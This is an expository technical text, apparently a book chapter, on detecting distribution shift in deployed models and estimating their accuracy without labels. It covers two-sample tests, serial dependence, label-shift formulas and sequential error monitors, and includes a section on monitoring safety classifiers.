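With realistic amounts of data, a test that compares all features together can miss a change in one of them because of the variation in the others. Singh gradually raised the ages in the census data by up to 20 years. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected this on up to 90% of the days with drift, while the MMD with default settings detected almost nothing. The MMD's kernel uses the distance between two people across all 14 features. A change in age may barely affect that distance, especially if other features have much larger scales.

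### A classifier that separates the samples

The third test uses a classifier to predict whether a case is from the reference sample or the new one. The tester trains it on half of each sample and measures its accuracy on the other half. If the distributions are the same and the samples are equally large, the classifier can do no better than chance on average, and the number of correct predictions approximately follows a binomial distribution with probability 1/2. With 200 held-out cases, 113 correct predictions are enough for an alarm at the 5% level.

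An analyst can also inspect the cases that the classifier most confidently assigns to the new sample. But the classifier can only detect differences that its type of model can represent. For example, a logistic regression on the raw features can't detect that a sensor has become noisier if its average reading is unchanged, because no straight boundary separates the wider distribution from the narrower one. Using half of the data for training also makes the test weak in small samples. In Singh's experiments, a logistic regression detected at most 46% of the days with drift.

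### Why testers summarise each case first

A small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. Testing each one separately with a Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.000016. The MMD loses power with so many numbers because the distances between random pairs of images become nearly equal. Testers therefore first reduce each case to a few numbers.

The model's own outputs are a convenient summary because the team already has them, and they are well suited to detecting label shift. In the flu clinic example, the share of flagged patients rises from 13.5% in summer to 31% in January, which a tester can see without any diagnoses. Label shift leaves this share unchanged only if the model flags patients with and without flu equally often. For more than two classes, the corresponding condition is that the matrix of the model's prediction rates for each true class is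 invertible. Lipton and colleagues proved in 2018 that any label shift then changes the distribution of the predictions.

Other shifts may not show up in the summary, since many different inputs produce the same output. If a spam filter starts receiving messages in a new language and the mix of scores stays the same, a test on the scores will pass even if the filter is now no more accurate than chance. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, admit that such cases are trivial to construct, but speculate that they are very unlikely unless someone causes them on purpose.

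### From *Failing Loudly* to newer benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues compared combinations of summaries and tests on two sets of images, handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). They altered the test images in ten ways, including noise, rotation and the removal of one class, and varied how many images they altered. The table gives the share of shifts that each combination detected at the 5% level, by the number of new images:

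| Summary and test | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's class probabilities, Kolmogorov–Smirnov on each | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| All pixels, Kolmogorov–Smirnov on each | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| 32 numbers from an untrained network, MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| All pixels, MMD | 14% | 28% | 55% | not run |
| Classifier trained to separate the samples | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

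The model's class probabilities worked best overall. To the surprise of Rabanser and colleagues, separate tests with the severe Bonferroni correction did about as well as the MMD. These results are averages, and detection rates varied widely between shifts. With the model's class probabilities and 10,000 images, the tests detected strong noise every time but weak noise only 10% of the time. Removing images of one class was also hard to detect, with rates of 7% for 100 images and 70% for 10,000. Each result is an average over only five random splits of the data, but *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) reports that a numerical reproduction of the benchmark matched the published results.

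They also found that the original training and test sets of MNIST, which should be a random split, differ significantly even without any shift added. The separating classifier flagged the sixes, which lean slightly to the right in the training set, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the sixes gave a p-value of $2.7\times10^{-10}$. The difference does not visibly reduce accuracy.

A larger benchmark, *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, August 2026), added four kinds of shift to seven real data streams and ranked 14 detectors by how accurately they raised alarms. Most of these detectors track a classifier's errors and need a label immediately after every prediction. ABCD(X), which monitors only the inputs, came first on all seven streams when features were suddenly swapped. Its average rank was 13.1 when two classes swapped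 labels, because it cannot detect a change that leaves the inputs the same.

Label-free detectors can miss a large change even when it affects the inputs they examine. Cerqueira and colleagues attribute the general weakness of these detectors to changes that affect only the labels, but that does not explain ABCD(X)'s average rank of 12.7 when they removed every case above the median of some feature, which changes the inputs.

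The most recent comparison is a short workshop paper by Almansour and Tonguz (2026), *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*. They trained image classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on others. On one of these, a small network's accuracy fell from 98% to 84%. They applied tests from two open-source monitoring libraries to the network's internal features, in windows of 16, 32 and 64 images. Detection generally improved with window size, and the Cramér–von Mises test, which uses the gaps between the cumulative distributions at all values instead of only the largest gap, did well even with 16 images. Methods that judged each image separately reached an AUROC of only 0.71 to 0.77. However, the detection rate for windows was calculated only on shifted windows, so a test that always raised an alarm would score 100%.

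### Monitoring four safety classifiers

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor on four safety classifiers, which are models that screen a language model's prompts or answers for harmful content. Two were small text classifiers, and two, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, were larger and built on language models. Each stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a different kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the same number from the start of the stream.

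The full design had 800 combinations of four classifiers, five kinds of shift, 20 random seeds and two window sizes. Leong counted a detection only if the monitor raised its first alarm after the shift began and raised none on a paired stream without a shift. By this standard, the monitor detected 86.8% of the shifts. With a window of 100, the mean delay was 39.7 prompts. Every shifted stream eventually triggered an alarm, so all 106 failures were due to false alarms, either before the shift or on the paired stream.

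Leong cautions that the experiment tests whether the monitor detects a constructed change in scores, not whether it detects lost accuracy. The reference prompts were harmless and the later ones mostly harmful, so even a perfect safety classifier would give the later prompts much higher scores and trigger the alarm. In one of the five conditions, harmful requests were supposed to be hidden in long harmless texts, but the program cut every text after 1,000 characters. This left 200 of the 300 prompts with no harmful request, yet the monitor still raised its alarms.

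The delay depended on both the classifier and the shift. For paraphrased requests, it averaged 28 prompts with one small classifier and 86 with ShieldGemma. A monitor tuned on one classifier may therefore be too slow on another.

A fixed window is also poor at detecting a small share of unusual prompts, because it discards old evidence. In a simulation, a window of 100 prompts detected the shift at least 80% of the time only if 20% or more of the prompts came from the new source. A CUSUM statistic, which accumulates small deviations, reached the same detection rate when 4% came from the new source, but took about 930 prompts to do so. On a realistic mixture of harmless prompts, however, one run of the CUSUM monitor raised false alarms on every stream, while another raised them on about 7% of streams. Leong could not reconcile the two results.

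Leong ran the MMD separately, on embeddings from inside the classifiers. It detected the shift in all 120 streams at the first opportunity, but by then the window already contained 100 shifted prompts and no old ones. The two tests' detection delays are therefore not comparable.

### Density-ratio weights that silently collapse

After an alarm, a team can use weighted conformal prediction to correct its prediction sets without waiting for new labels. This method gives more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new data. The ideal weight is the density ratio $q(x)/p(x)$, which the team can estimate with the same kind of classifier that separates the samples. If the samples are equally large and the classifier gives a case a probability $c$ of being new, the weight is $c/(1-c)$. Leong limited the weights to between 0.1 and 10.

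For three of the four safety classifiers, this correction had almost no effect. Their embeddings contain between 768 and 4,096 numbers, and with only a few hundred prompts a logistic regression could separate the two samples perfectly. The regression gave every calibration prompt a near-zero probability of being new, so all the weights fell to the minimum of 0.1, which is equivalent to using no weights. The program gave no error message, and the usual diagnostic looked good because the effective sample size of the weights, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, was about 300, the highest possible value for 300 calibration prompts.

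Reducing the embeddings to 32 numbers with principal component analysis restored useful weights. On the jailbreak prompts, the share of prediction sets that contained the true label rose from 56% to 89% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69% to 90% for ShieldGemma, against a target of 90%. With 128 numbers, the weights collapsed again for both models. Leong did not measure this recovery on the other shifts. The calibration prompts were all harmless and the later ones all harmful, so the labels changed as well as the inputs.

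In a control experiment, Leong randomly split harmless prompts into two groups and trained the logistic regression to separate them. For one of the small classifiers, the regression classified about 94% of the training prompts correctly, but its AUROC on held-out prompts was 0.53, close to guessing. This suggests that held-out cases can reveal the problem, so a team should measure the separating classifier on them before using its weights, as the two-sample test does before raising an alarm.

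### How serial dependence causes false alarms

The thresholds of all three tests assume that cases are independent, or at least exchangeable. Rabanser and colleagues left correlated data streams as an open question. Cerqueira and colleagues shuffled every stream before adding a shift, and Singh drew each batch at random, so their benchmarks can't show how often serial dependence causes false alarms.

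The simplest case is a test of an average against a known mean. The quantity in the daily forecast example has a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of $0.8^k$ between values $k$ days apart. The variance of the average of $n$ values is

$$\frac1n\Big[1+2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\Big(1-\frac kn\Big)0.8^k\Big]\approx\frac1n\cdot\frac{1+0.8}{1-0.8}=\frac9n,$$

which is nine times the i.i.d. value. With 100 values, a tester who assumes independence raises an alarm if the average is more than 0.196 from zero. The average actually has a standard deviation of about 0.29 instead of 0.1, so she raises a false alarm about half the time. More data doesn't help, because the threshold and the standard deviation shrink together. *Some t-tests for N-of-1 trials with serial correlation* (2019) reports the same problem for ordinary t-tests in simulations, where longer series did not improve their false-alarm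 rates and sometimes made them worse.

If the tester compares the 100 values with 100 independent reference values instead of a known mean, the false-alarm rate falls from about half to about 37%. It falls because the threshold now also allows for random variation in the reference sample, which the test estimates correctly because the reference values are independent. With a very large reference sample, the rate returns to about half.

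Permutation thresholds can also be too low when neighbouring cases in the stream are similar. Shuffling individual cases spreads neighbours evenly over both samples, so the shuffled samples differ less than two real stretches of the stream do. Similar cases can also mislead a classifier trained to separate the reference sample from recent data. If one network outage causes 400 nearly identical complaints in the latest window, a random split puts about half of them in the training data and half in the held-out data. The classifier then correctly labels the held-out complaints as recent, which looks like a shift even if such outages are no more frequent than before.

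Many monitors also test overlapping windows, such as the latest 300 cases after every new case. *Sequential Drift Detection in Deep Learning Classifiers* (2020) warns that overlap compounds the problem of repeated testing. However, neighbouring windows share nearly all their cases, so their false alarms cluster. If a team tests after every case at a level of 1/1,000, the first false alarm therefore takes more than 1,000 cases to appear on average. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) describes this as a fault too, because in practice the resulting detectors often miss real shifts without their users knowing.

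### Thresholds for dependent data

One remedy is to permute blocks of consecutive cases instead of single cases. Each block keeps its internal order, so the shuffled samples contain realistic runs of similar values. For the stream with a correlation of 0.8, the averages of neighbouring blocks of 25 cases still have a correlation of about 0.11, so the test is only approximately valid.

Permuting blocks instead of single cases leaves far fewer possible arrangements. Two windows of 100 cases each make eight blocks of 25, and there are 70 ways to choose four of the eight for the first window. Swapping the two windows does not change the MMD, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. With blocks of 50, it is 2/6, and the test can never raise an alarm at the 5% level. Strongly dependent data require long blocks and therefore long windows, which delay the alarm.

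Another remedy is to set the threshold from past periods in which nothing went wrong. The team runs the monitor on many such periods, records the largest value of the statistic in each, and chooses a threshold that only a few of these values exceed. This accounts for both serial dependence and overlapping windows, provided that the past periods contain both.

Setting an alarm threshold from past data requires a long and representative history. To estimate a threshold that only 1% of weeks without a shift would exceed, a team needs at least 100 such weeks, and an unnoticed shift in one of them can make the threshold too high. Leong used the 97th percentile of 50 streams, which depends on the two or three largest values. The false-alarm rates on the paired streams ranged from 2% to 9.5% across the four classifiers, even though those streams were not fully separate from the ones used to set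 the thresholds.

Leong also measured how often false alarms occur when thresholds are set on unrepresentative data. With thresholds set on prompts from a single dataset, the false-alarm rate was 4.3% on similar prompts but 23.4% on a harmless mixture that included code, creative writing and long conversations. Resetting the thresholds on the mixture lowered that rate to 2.6%.

No method recovers the information that dependence removes. With a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring cases, the effective sample size for an average is about a ninth of the number of cases, so a correct test needs about 900 cases to detect a change that it could detect with 100 independent ones. A tester can also keep only every fifteenth case, which lowers the correlation between neighbours to about 0.04, but this discards even more information.

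### Changes of order that two-sample tests miss

Dependence can also break exchangeability without triggering an alarm. Suppose a faulty buffer collects 1,000 sensor readings and releases them sorted from lowest to highest. A model that uses the previous reading to predict the next one will make large errors, but $D$ and the MMD are the same as for the unsorted readings, because neither formula uses their order. The separating classifier can't detect the sorting either if it takes one reading at a time as input.

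Negative dependence makes false alarms rarer than they would be on i.i.d. data. If the correlation between neighbouring readings is −0.8 instead of 0.8, high and low values tend to alternate, and the variance of a long average falls to a ninth of its i.i.d. value. A 5% test of the average then has a false-alarm rate of less than one in ten million, even though the readings are as strongly dependent as before.

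A tester can include the order of readings in the comparison by treating each pair of consecutive readings as one case. Among independent, normally distributed readings, neighbours fall on the same side of the average half the time. If neighbours have a correlation of −0.8, they do so only about 20% of the time, and the MMD or a suitable classifier can detect the difference. Because consecutive pairs share a reading, the tester has to use pairs that don't overlap, which halves the number of cases, or permute blocks. Pairs also reveal only short-range patterns. To detect a change in a weekly cycle of hourly readings, the tester would need cases of up to 168 numbers each, which would again raise the problems of high dimension.

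## Estimating errors without labels

A two-sample test can show that new cases differ from the reference sample, but not how many of them the model gets wrong. A bank that must wait years for loan outcomes wants to know its model's error rate now. Several methods estimate the error rate from unlabelled cases, using the model's confidence, its mix of predictions or a second model. Each method relies on an assumption about how the new data differ from the reference data, and unlabelled data alone can't confirm that assumption.

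### Confidence and confidence thresholds

A classifier's confidence is the probability that it gives to its chosen class, $c(x)=\max_j f_j(x)$. The simplest estimate of accuracy on $m$ new cases is the average confidence,

$$\hat a=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m c(x_i).$$

This estimate is correct if the model's confidence matches its accuracy on the new cases. Neural networks are often overconfident, so developers usually apply temperature scaling first. They divide the network's raw outputs by a constant chosen to make confidence match accuracy on labelled reference data.

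A variant, the difference of confidences, estimates accuracy by adding the change in average confidence to the accuracy measured on the reference cases. It works even if the model is overconfident, provided that the gap between confidence and accuracy stays the same.

A third method, average thresholded confidence, comes from Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. The tester chooses a threshold $t$ so that the share of reference cases with confidence below $t$ equals the model's error rate on those cases. The estimated error rate on new data is the share of new cases below the same threshold,

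$$\hat e=\frac1m\,\#\{i: c(x_i)<t\}.$$

The cases below the threshold don't have to be the ones that the model gets wrong. Only the two shares have to stay equal.

Suppose a model is right on 92% of reference cases, its average confidence there is 95%, and 8% of the confidences are below 0.7. On new cases, the average confidence falls to 90% and the share below 0.7 rises to 19%. The estimated accuracy on the new cases is 90% by average confidence, 87% by the difference of confidences and 81% by the threshold.

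Garg and colleagues proved that the threshold method works in one artificial problem. The classifier uses two features, one that determines the label and one that is only correlated with it. The old threshold still estimates accuracy correctly in large samples, however much that correlation changes after deployment. But if the range of the first feature shrinks, the method can overestimate accuracy.

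### Disagreement between two models

Jiang and colleagues proposed in 2021 to train the same type of model twice on the same data, with different random settings. The estimated error rate is the share of new cases on which the two models disagree,

$$\hat e=\frac1m\,\#\{i: f(x_i)\ne f'(x_i)\}.$$

Suppose that whenever 70% of such retrained models call an image a cat, it is a cat with probability 70%, and likewise for every other percentage and class. A second model's answer then has the same distribution as the true label, so the first model disagrees with the second model as often as it is wrong.

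Shared mistakes make the estimate too low. If two models each get 8% of cases wrong, but make the same mistake on 5% of cases, they disagree on only 6%.

### Solving for a label shift

If only the class frequencies have changed, a tester can calculate the new ones from the model's predictions. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) give three conditions for this in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. The inputs within each class must have the same distribution as before, every class in the new data must also occur in the reference data, and the confusion matrix must be invertible. Its entry $C_{ij}$ is the share of reference cases that belong to class $j$ and receive the prediction $i$.

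A prediction depends only on the input, so if each class looks the same, the model also makes each prediction at the same rate within each class. The share $\mu_i$ of new cases that receive prediction $i$ is therefore

$$\mu_i=\sum_j C_{ij}\,w_j,\qquad w_j=\frac{q(y=j)}{p(y=j)},$$

where $w_j$ is the factor by which class $j$ has become more or less common. The tester knows $C$ from the reference data and $\mu$ from the new predictions, so she can solve for $w=C^{-1}\mu$.

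With two classes, one line of algebra is enough. Let $s$ be the probability that the model flags a positive case, $r$ the probability that it flags a negative one, and $u$ the share of new cases that it flags. If $\pi$ is the unknown share of positive cases, then $u=s\pi+r(1-\pi)$, and so

$$\pi=\frac{u-r}{s-r}.$$

The flu clinic's model flags 80% of flu patients and 10% of the others. When it flags 31% of all patients in January, the estimated share with flu is $(0.31-0.10)/(0.80-0.10)=0.30$, which matches the true share. The model's estimated accuracy is then $0.8\times0.3+0.9\times0.7=0.87$, compared with 0.895 in summer.

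Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true value as both samples grow, even for a biased or uncalibrated model, but it takes much more data when the model is poor. With 300 new patients, the clinic's estimate of 30% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, ignoring errors in $s$ and $r$. If the model flagged 50% of flu patients and 40% of the others, the divisor would be 0.1 instead of 0.7, and the standard error would rise to about 29 points.

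The formula can also be wrong without any visible sign. Suppose a new strain has milder symptoms, and the model flags only 50% of the patients who have it. If 30% of patients have flu, the model flags 22% of all patients, and the clinic calculates that 17% have flu and that the model is 88% accurate, when its real accuracy is 78%. Occasionally the result is impossible. If the model flagged only 5% of a large number of patients, the estimated share with flu would be −7%, so at least one of the method's conditions must have failed.

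*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes a version that builds the matrix from predicted probabilities instead of final decisions. It also describes a related method that estimates the class frequencies by maximum likelihood. Once some labels arrive, the team can check a proposed correction with the betting method in *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026). This method accumulates evidence that can confirm the correction fits the incoming labels, but it doesn't measure the size of the shift.

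### Two worlds that look the same without labels

No method can estimate accuracy from unlabelled data without an assumption like these. Suppose a model answers a stream of yes-or-no questions with 90% confidence in every answer. In the stable world, each answer is right with probability 0.9, as it was on the reference data. In the changed world, each is right with probability 0.6. The reference data, the new questions, and the model's answers and confidences are the same in both worlds, so a method that uses only these cannot determine which accuracy is correct.

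Any monitor without new labels computes its result from these data alone, possibly with some random numbers. Its results therefore have the same distribution in both worlds. If it raises a false alarm in the stable world with probability 5%, it also raises an alarm in the changed world with probability 5%, so its power equals its false-alarm rate. If it reports an accuracy of $a$, then

$$|a-0.9|+|a-0.6|\ge0.3,$$

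so the report is wrong by at least 15 percentage points in one of the worlds. A billion unlabelled questions would not help. Average confidence gives 90% in both worlds, which is 30 points too high in the changed one. The proof also covers checks of whether a model's forecasts are coherent, since they use no outcomes either.

Garg and colleagues prove more generally that nobody can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data, even with perfect knowledge of the reference distribution and the new inputs, unless an assumption about the shift fixes $p(y\mid x)$ on that data.

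They also show that covariate shift and label shift can imply different accuracies for the same unlabelled data. The flu clinic is a simple example. Under label shift, its accuracy in January is 87%. But suppose the shift is in the inputs, and a flag means the same as in summer, when about 30% of flagged patients had flu and 99% of the others did not. Weighting these rates by the new shares of flagged and unflagged patients gives

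$$0.31\times0.296+0.69\times0.988\approx0.77.$$

This method, importance weighting, reweights labelled reference cases to match the new inputs. To choose between 87% and 77%, the clinic needs labels or medical knowledge, such as whether the illness itself has become more common.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes an unchanged $p(y\mid x)$ as a common assumption of performance estimation. Concept shift violates it, and it can defeat each of the methods:

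| Method | What must hold on the new data | Failure under concept shift |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | Confidence equals accuracy on average | Confidence stays high while accuracy falls |
| Difference of confidences | Confidence and accuracy change by the same amount | Confidence doesn't change, so neither does the estimate |
| Confidence threshold | The share below the old threshold equals the error rate | New errors occur above the threshold |
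| Disagreement | A second model's answers vary as the true labels do | Both models give the same outdated answers |
| Confusion matrix | Each class looks as it did before | The calculated class frequencies are wrong |
| Importance weighting | Each input has the same label probabilities as before | The reweighted labels are out of date |

Physicists face the same problem when they train models on simulations and apply them to real measurements. *Unknown Unknowns* (Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro et al., 2026), a review of wrongly specified models in physics, distinguishes between detectably unusual data and biased inferences. Either can occur without the other. For example, astronomers often estimate galaxies' distances from their colours, after calibrating the estimates on a smaller sample with precisely measured distances. If that sample contains too many bright, nearby galaxies, the estimates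 for the full survey can be biased without anyone noticing. After interest rates rise, the house-price model likewise gives biased predictions for ordinary-looking inputs. Conversely, a test may detect a discrepancy that barely affects the quantity physicists want to measure.

### Measured errors on real shifts

Garg and colleagues compared the methods on image and text classifiers, using labels from the shifted data only to measure true accuracy. The table shows the average absolute difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, after temperature scaling on reference data. The threshold method's results are for the version that uses the entropy of the predicted probabilities rather than the highest probability.

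| Shifted data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Disagreement | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, other image collections | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Objects of kinds absent from training | 29.9 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

The threshold method was the best in every row, but an error of 18 points is too large for most decisions. The last row includes artificially damaged images as well as natural ones. Temperature scaling also mattered, since without it average confidence had an error of 33.5 points on satellite images. Disagreement may have done poorly on reviews because the text classifiers started from the same pretrained model and so made the same mistakes.

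Some methods instead fit a regression line on labelled data from earlier shifts to predict accuracy on later ones. On a dataset of living things of kinds absent from training, the regression reduced the error of the difference-of-confidences method from 24.4 to 13.3 points. The threshold method had an error of 10.2 points without labelled data from earlier shifts.

These 2022 experiments mostly changed the inputs while leaving the correct label for a given input the same. For example, a satellite image of an airport shows an airport regardless of who took it or when. Small errors on such data are therefore no evidence that the methods would work under concept shift.

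*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) points out another weakness. If one class is much more common than the others in training, a classifier tends to be overconfident when it predicts that class and underconfident when it predicts a rare one. A single temperature can make the average confidence correct on reference data without fixing either error. If the class frequencies then change, the errors no longer cancel.

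MOVAL, a tool from Li and colleagues, calibrates each class separately and combines several confidence scores. This lets it estimate measures other than accuracy, such as sensitivity, the share of positive cases that the model finds. Across six tasks and 6,572 test settings, they report 43% lower estimation error than existing methods in real-world classification, and over 50% lower in segmentation, where the model labels every pixel of an image. These are relative reductions, so they don't show whether the remaining error is small. Li and colleagues mainly study changes in how images are acquired, such as a different scanner, which usually don't change the correct diagnosis.

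*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) found that error estimates based on average confidence became less reliable as the mix of predicted labels moved away from its original distribution. An alternative based on optimal transport, which measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into another, was less sensitive to this change. Most of its error-rate estimates were within 10 percentage points of the true rate. The method uses the label frequencies in the training data as its reference, so a real change in those frequencies could make its estimates less accurate.

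### Sequential alarms from predicted errors

Estimating accuracy once is not enough for a team that watches a stream and wants an alarm when errors increase. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, adapt a method of Podkopaev and Ramdas that tracks labelled losses. They replace the unavailable losses with the output of a second model, the error predictor:

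1. Using half of a labelled calibration set, train the error predictor $\hat r(x)$ to predict the size of the main model's error from the input alone.
2. On the other half, choose a threshold $q$ for a large true error and a threshold $\hat q$ for a large predicted error. The aim is for cases with $\hat r(x)>\hat q$ to include as many large true errors as possible, with at most 20% of them being wrong selections.
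3. After deployment, track the share of cases with $\hat r(x)>\hat q$.
4. Raise an alarm when this share is too high to be consistent with the reference rate of large errors.

Suppose 12% of calibration cases have large errors. The error predictor selects 10% of all cases, of which 8 percentage points are correct selections and 2 are wrong ones. If it selects 20% of cases after deployment, and wrong selections still make up at most 2% of all cases, then at least 18% of cases have large errors. In symbols, the lower bound on the rate of large errors after $t$ cases is

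$$L_t=\frac1t\sum_{k=1}^t \mathbb 1\{\hat r(x_k)>\hat q\}-\hat F_0-w_t-w_n,$$

where $\hat F_0$ is the share of wrong selections in the calibration data, here 2%. The margins $w_t$ and $w_n$ allow for chance, and $w_t$ comes from a confidence sequence, a set of bounds that hold at all times simultaneously with a chosen probability. The team can therefore check for an alarm after every case.

The cautious version of the test compares $L_t$ with an upper bound on the 12% rate of large errors. A more powerful version, which Amoukou and colleagues use in their main experiments, compares it with an upper bound on the 8% that were correct selections.

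The probability of ever raising a false alarm is guaranteed to stay below a chosen level if wrong selections never make up a larger share of the deployed cases so far than of the reference distribution. This assumption held in only about half of the experiments, although in the others the excess was often below one percentage point. The assumption does not prevent missed alarms. After a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged, the error predictor selects the same share of cases as before, so the test is no more likely to raise an alarm than it was without the shift.

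In one experiment, Amoukou and colleagues tested the method on more than 7,000 artificial shifts in four tabular datasets. The error predictors were poor, explaining at most about a quarter of the variation in the errors. Even so, the method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Simply averaging the predicted errors detected 67%, with 41% of alarms being false. (These figures are shares of alarms, not false-alarm rates.)

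To test the method on natural shifts, Amoukou and colleagues trained a classifier on 2014 census data from each US state to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied it to the other states' data from 2014 to 2018. The method detected only 48% of the harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. Its alarms came an average of 427 cases after the shift began. Averaging the predicted errors instead detected 1% of the shifts. The study counted any increase in error as harmful, so some of the missed shifts may have been too small to matter.

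### Alarms from forced disagreement

A tester can also use disagreement as an alarm by training a second model to disagree with the original. Detectron, a method from 2022, trains the second model to match the original on reference data while contradicting it on as many new cases as possible. It raises an alarm if the second model contradicts the original much more easily on new cases than on reference ones. The reasoning is that the reference data do little to determine the right answers for new cases that are so easy to contradict.

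However, uncertain answers may still be right. Amoukou and colleagues describe a classifier that remains perfect when its inputs move to a new region. A second model can fit all the reference data and still give different answers there, which causes a false alarm. In their comparison on health-survey data with 2,000 deployed cases, Detectron detected 96% of harmful shifts, but 61% of its alarms were false. The error-predictor method detected 40%, and 2% of its alarms were false.

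Later versions are designed to reduce these false alarms. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) reports low false-alarm rates under harmless shifts for a disagreement monitor called D3M. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) presents CALD, which monitors prior-fitted networks. These networks receive a table of labelled examples as a prompt and predict labels for new rows without further training.

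CALD briefly retrains the network's last layers to fit a small labelled set of reference cases, called the anchor, while contradicting the network's original predictions on the new batch. If the new batch resembles the reference data, contradicting those predictions also makes the network worse on the anchor. If the batch is very different, the network can do both, and its loss on the anchor ends up lower. The tester repeats the procedure on 50 batches of reference data and raises an alarm if the anchor loss for the new batch is below the 5% quantile of the anchor losses from those runs.

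The ranking argument behind conformal p-values limits the false-alarm rate to $0.05+1/51$, or about 7%, if batches from the reference period are exchangeable. In tests without a shift, the average rate was between 6.4% and 6.8%.

The main comparison covered 14 datasets, with batches of 128 cases. With one of the two networks, TabICL, CALD detected at least 99% of the shifted batches on six of the seven datasets where accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points, and 71% on the seventh. On the other seven datasets, accuracy rose or fell by less than 4.8 points. CALD raised an alarm on every shifted batch of two of these, one where accuracy fell by 4.4 points and one where it rose by 2.3. An MMD test raised an alarm on every batch of five of them, so CALD was more selective but still far from reliable.

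For that comparison, Nguyen and colleagues chose CALD's learning rate using data known to be shifted, which a team would not have before an unknown shift. A fixed rate gave almost the same average performance, but it lowered TabICL's AUROC from 0.996 to 0.769 on one image dataset. Nguyen and colleagues state that concept shift is outside CALD's scope. The labelled anchor can't help with it because its labels predate the shift.

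### Adding a few labels

Even a small random sample of new labels can distinguish the two cases that no amount of unlabelled data could. Suppose the team checks 30 answers and raises an alarm if 7 or more are wrong. This check has a 2.6% chance of a false alarm if the model is still right 90% of the time, and a 98% chance of catching the drop if it is right only 60% of the time.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines labelled and unlabelled cases using prediction-powered inference. In its basic form, this method averages the predicted losses $\hat\ell$ over $N$ unlabelled cases, then corrects the average with the true losses $\ell$ on $n$ labelled ones:

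$$\hat R=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\hat\ell(x_i)+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\big[\ell_j-\hat\ell(x_j)\big].$$

In the changed world, the predicted error rate is still 10%, but about 40% of the labelled answers are wrong. The correction therefore adds about 30 percentage points, which raises the estimate to about 40%. If the labelled cases are a random sample, the estimate is correct on average even when the error predictor is bad. A good predictor makes the estimate more precise because the correction varies less from case to case.

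The paper applies this to a running estimate of the loss and still limits the false-alarm rate. In experiments on three tasks, it reports better detection of harmful shifts than with labelled or unlabelled data alone. The sample must be random because the labels that arrive first may come from unusual cases, as with early loan defaults.

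## Telling harmful shifts from harmless ones

Most of the tests described so far detect changes in the data, but a large change can leave a model's accuracy almost untouched. A model can also become much worse while its inputs look the same. A team that has some labels can instead test directly whether its model makes more errors than before.

### Changes without harm and harm without visible changes

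Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulate two classes whose features form well-separated clouds. After deployment, the share of class 1 falls from 70% to 30%. A test that uses the labels will soon reject exchangeability, but the error rate of the best classifier for the old mix rises only from 2.0% to 3.0%, and few teams would retrain a model for that.

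If the classes overlap more, the direction of the shift matters. In a second simulation, class 1 makes up 25% of the reference cases, and the best classifier for those cases gets 12.7% of them wrong. Its error rate rises to 26.0% when the share of class 1 increases to 75%, but falls to 8.7% when the share drops to 10%. With enough cases, an exchangeability test will detect both shifts.

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, constructed an extreme example of a harmless shift with two chest X-ray classifiers. Each classifier is a neural network that summarises an image in 1,024 numbers and computes its outputs from them in a final linear layer. The researchers altered the summaries only in directions that do not affect the final layer's result, so the outputs stayed the same apart from rounding errors. An MMD test on the summaries detected the change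 in all six experiments, while an MMD test on the outputs never raised an alarm.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a harmful shift with a hypothetical hospital model that predicts the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening complication of infection, from a patient's age. A new microbial strain appears that is especially severe in children. This concept shift makes the model underestimate children's risk, even if the mix of ages in the hospital stays the same.

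### Tracking the loss with two bounds

Podkopaev and Ramdas test the model's risk, which is its expected loss. They allow any loss with fixed limits, such as 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. The team chooses a tolerance $\varepsilon$ in advance, the increase in risk that it is willing to accept. If $R_S$ is the risk on reference data and $R_T$ the risk after deployment, the null hypothesis is

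$$R_T\le R_S+\varepsilon.$$

The test has three steps:

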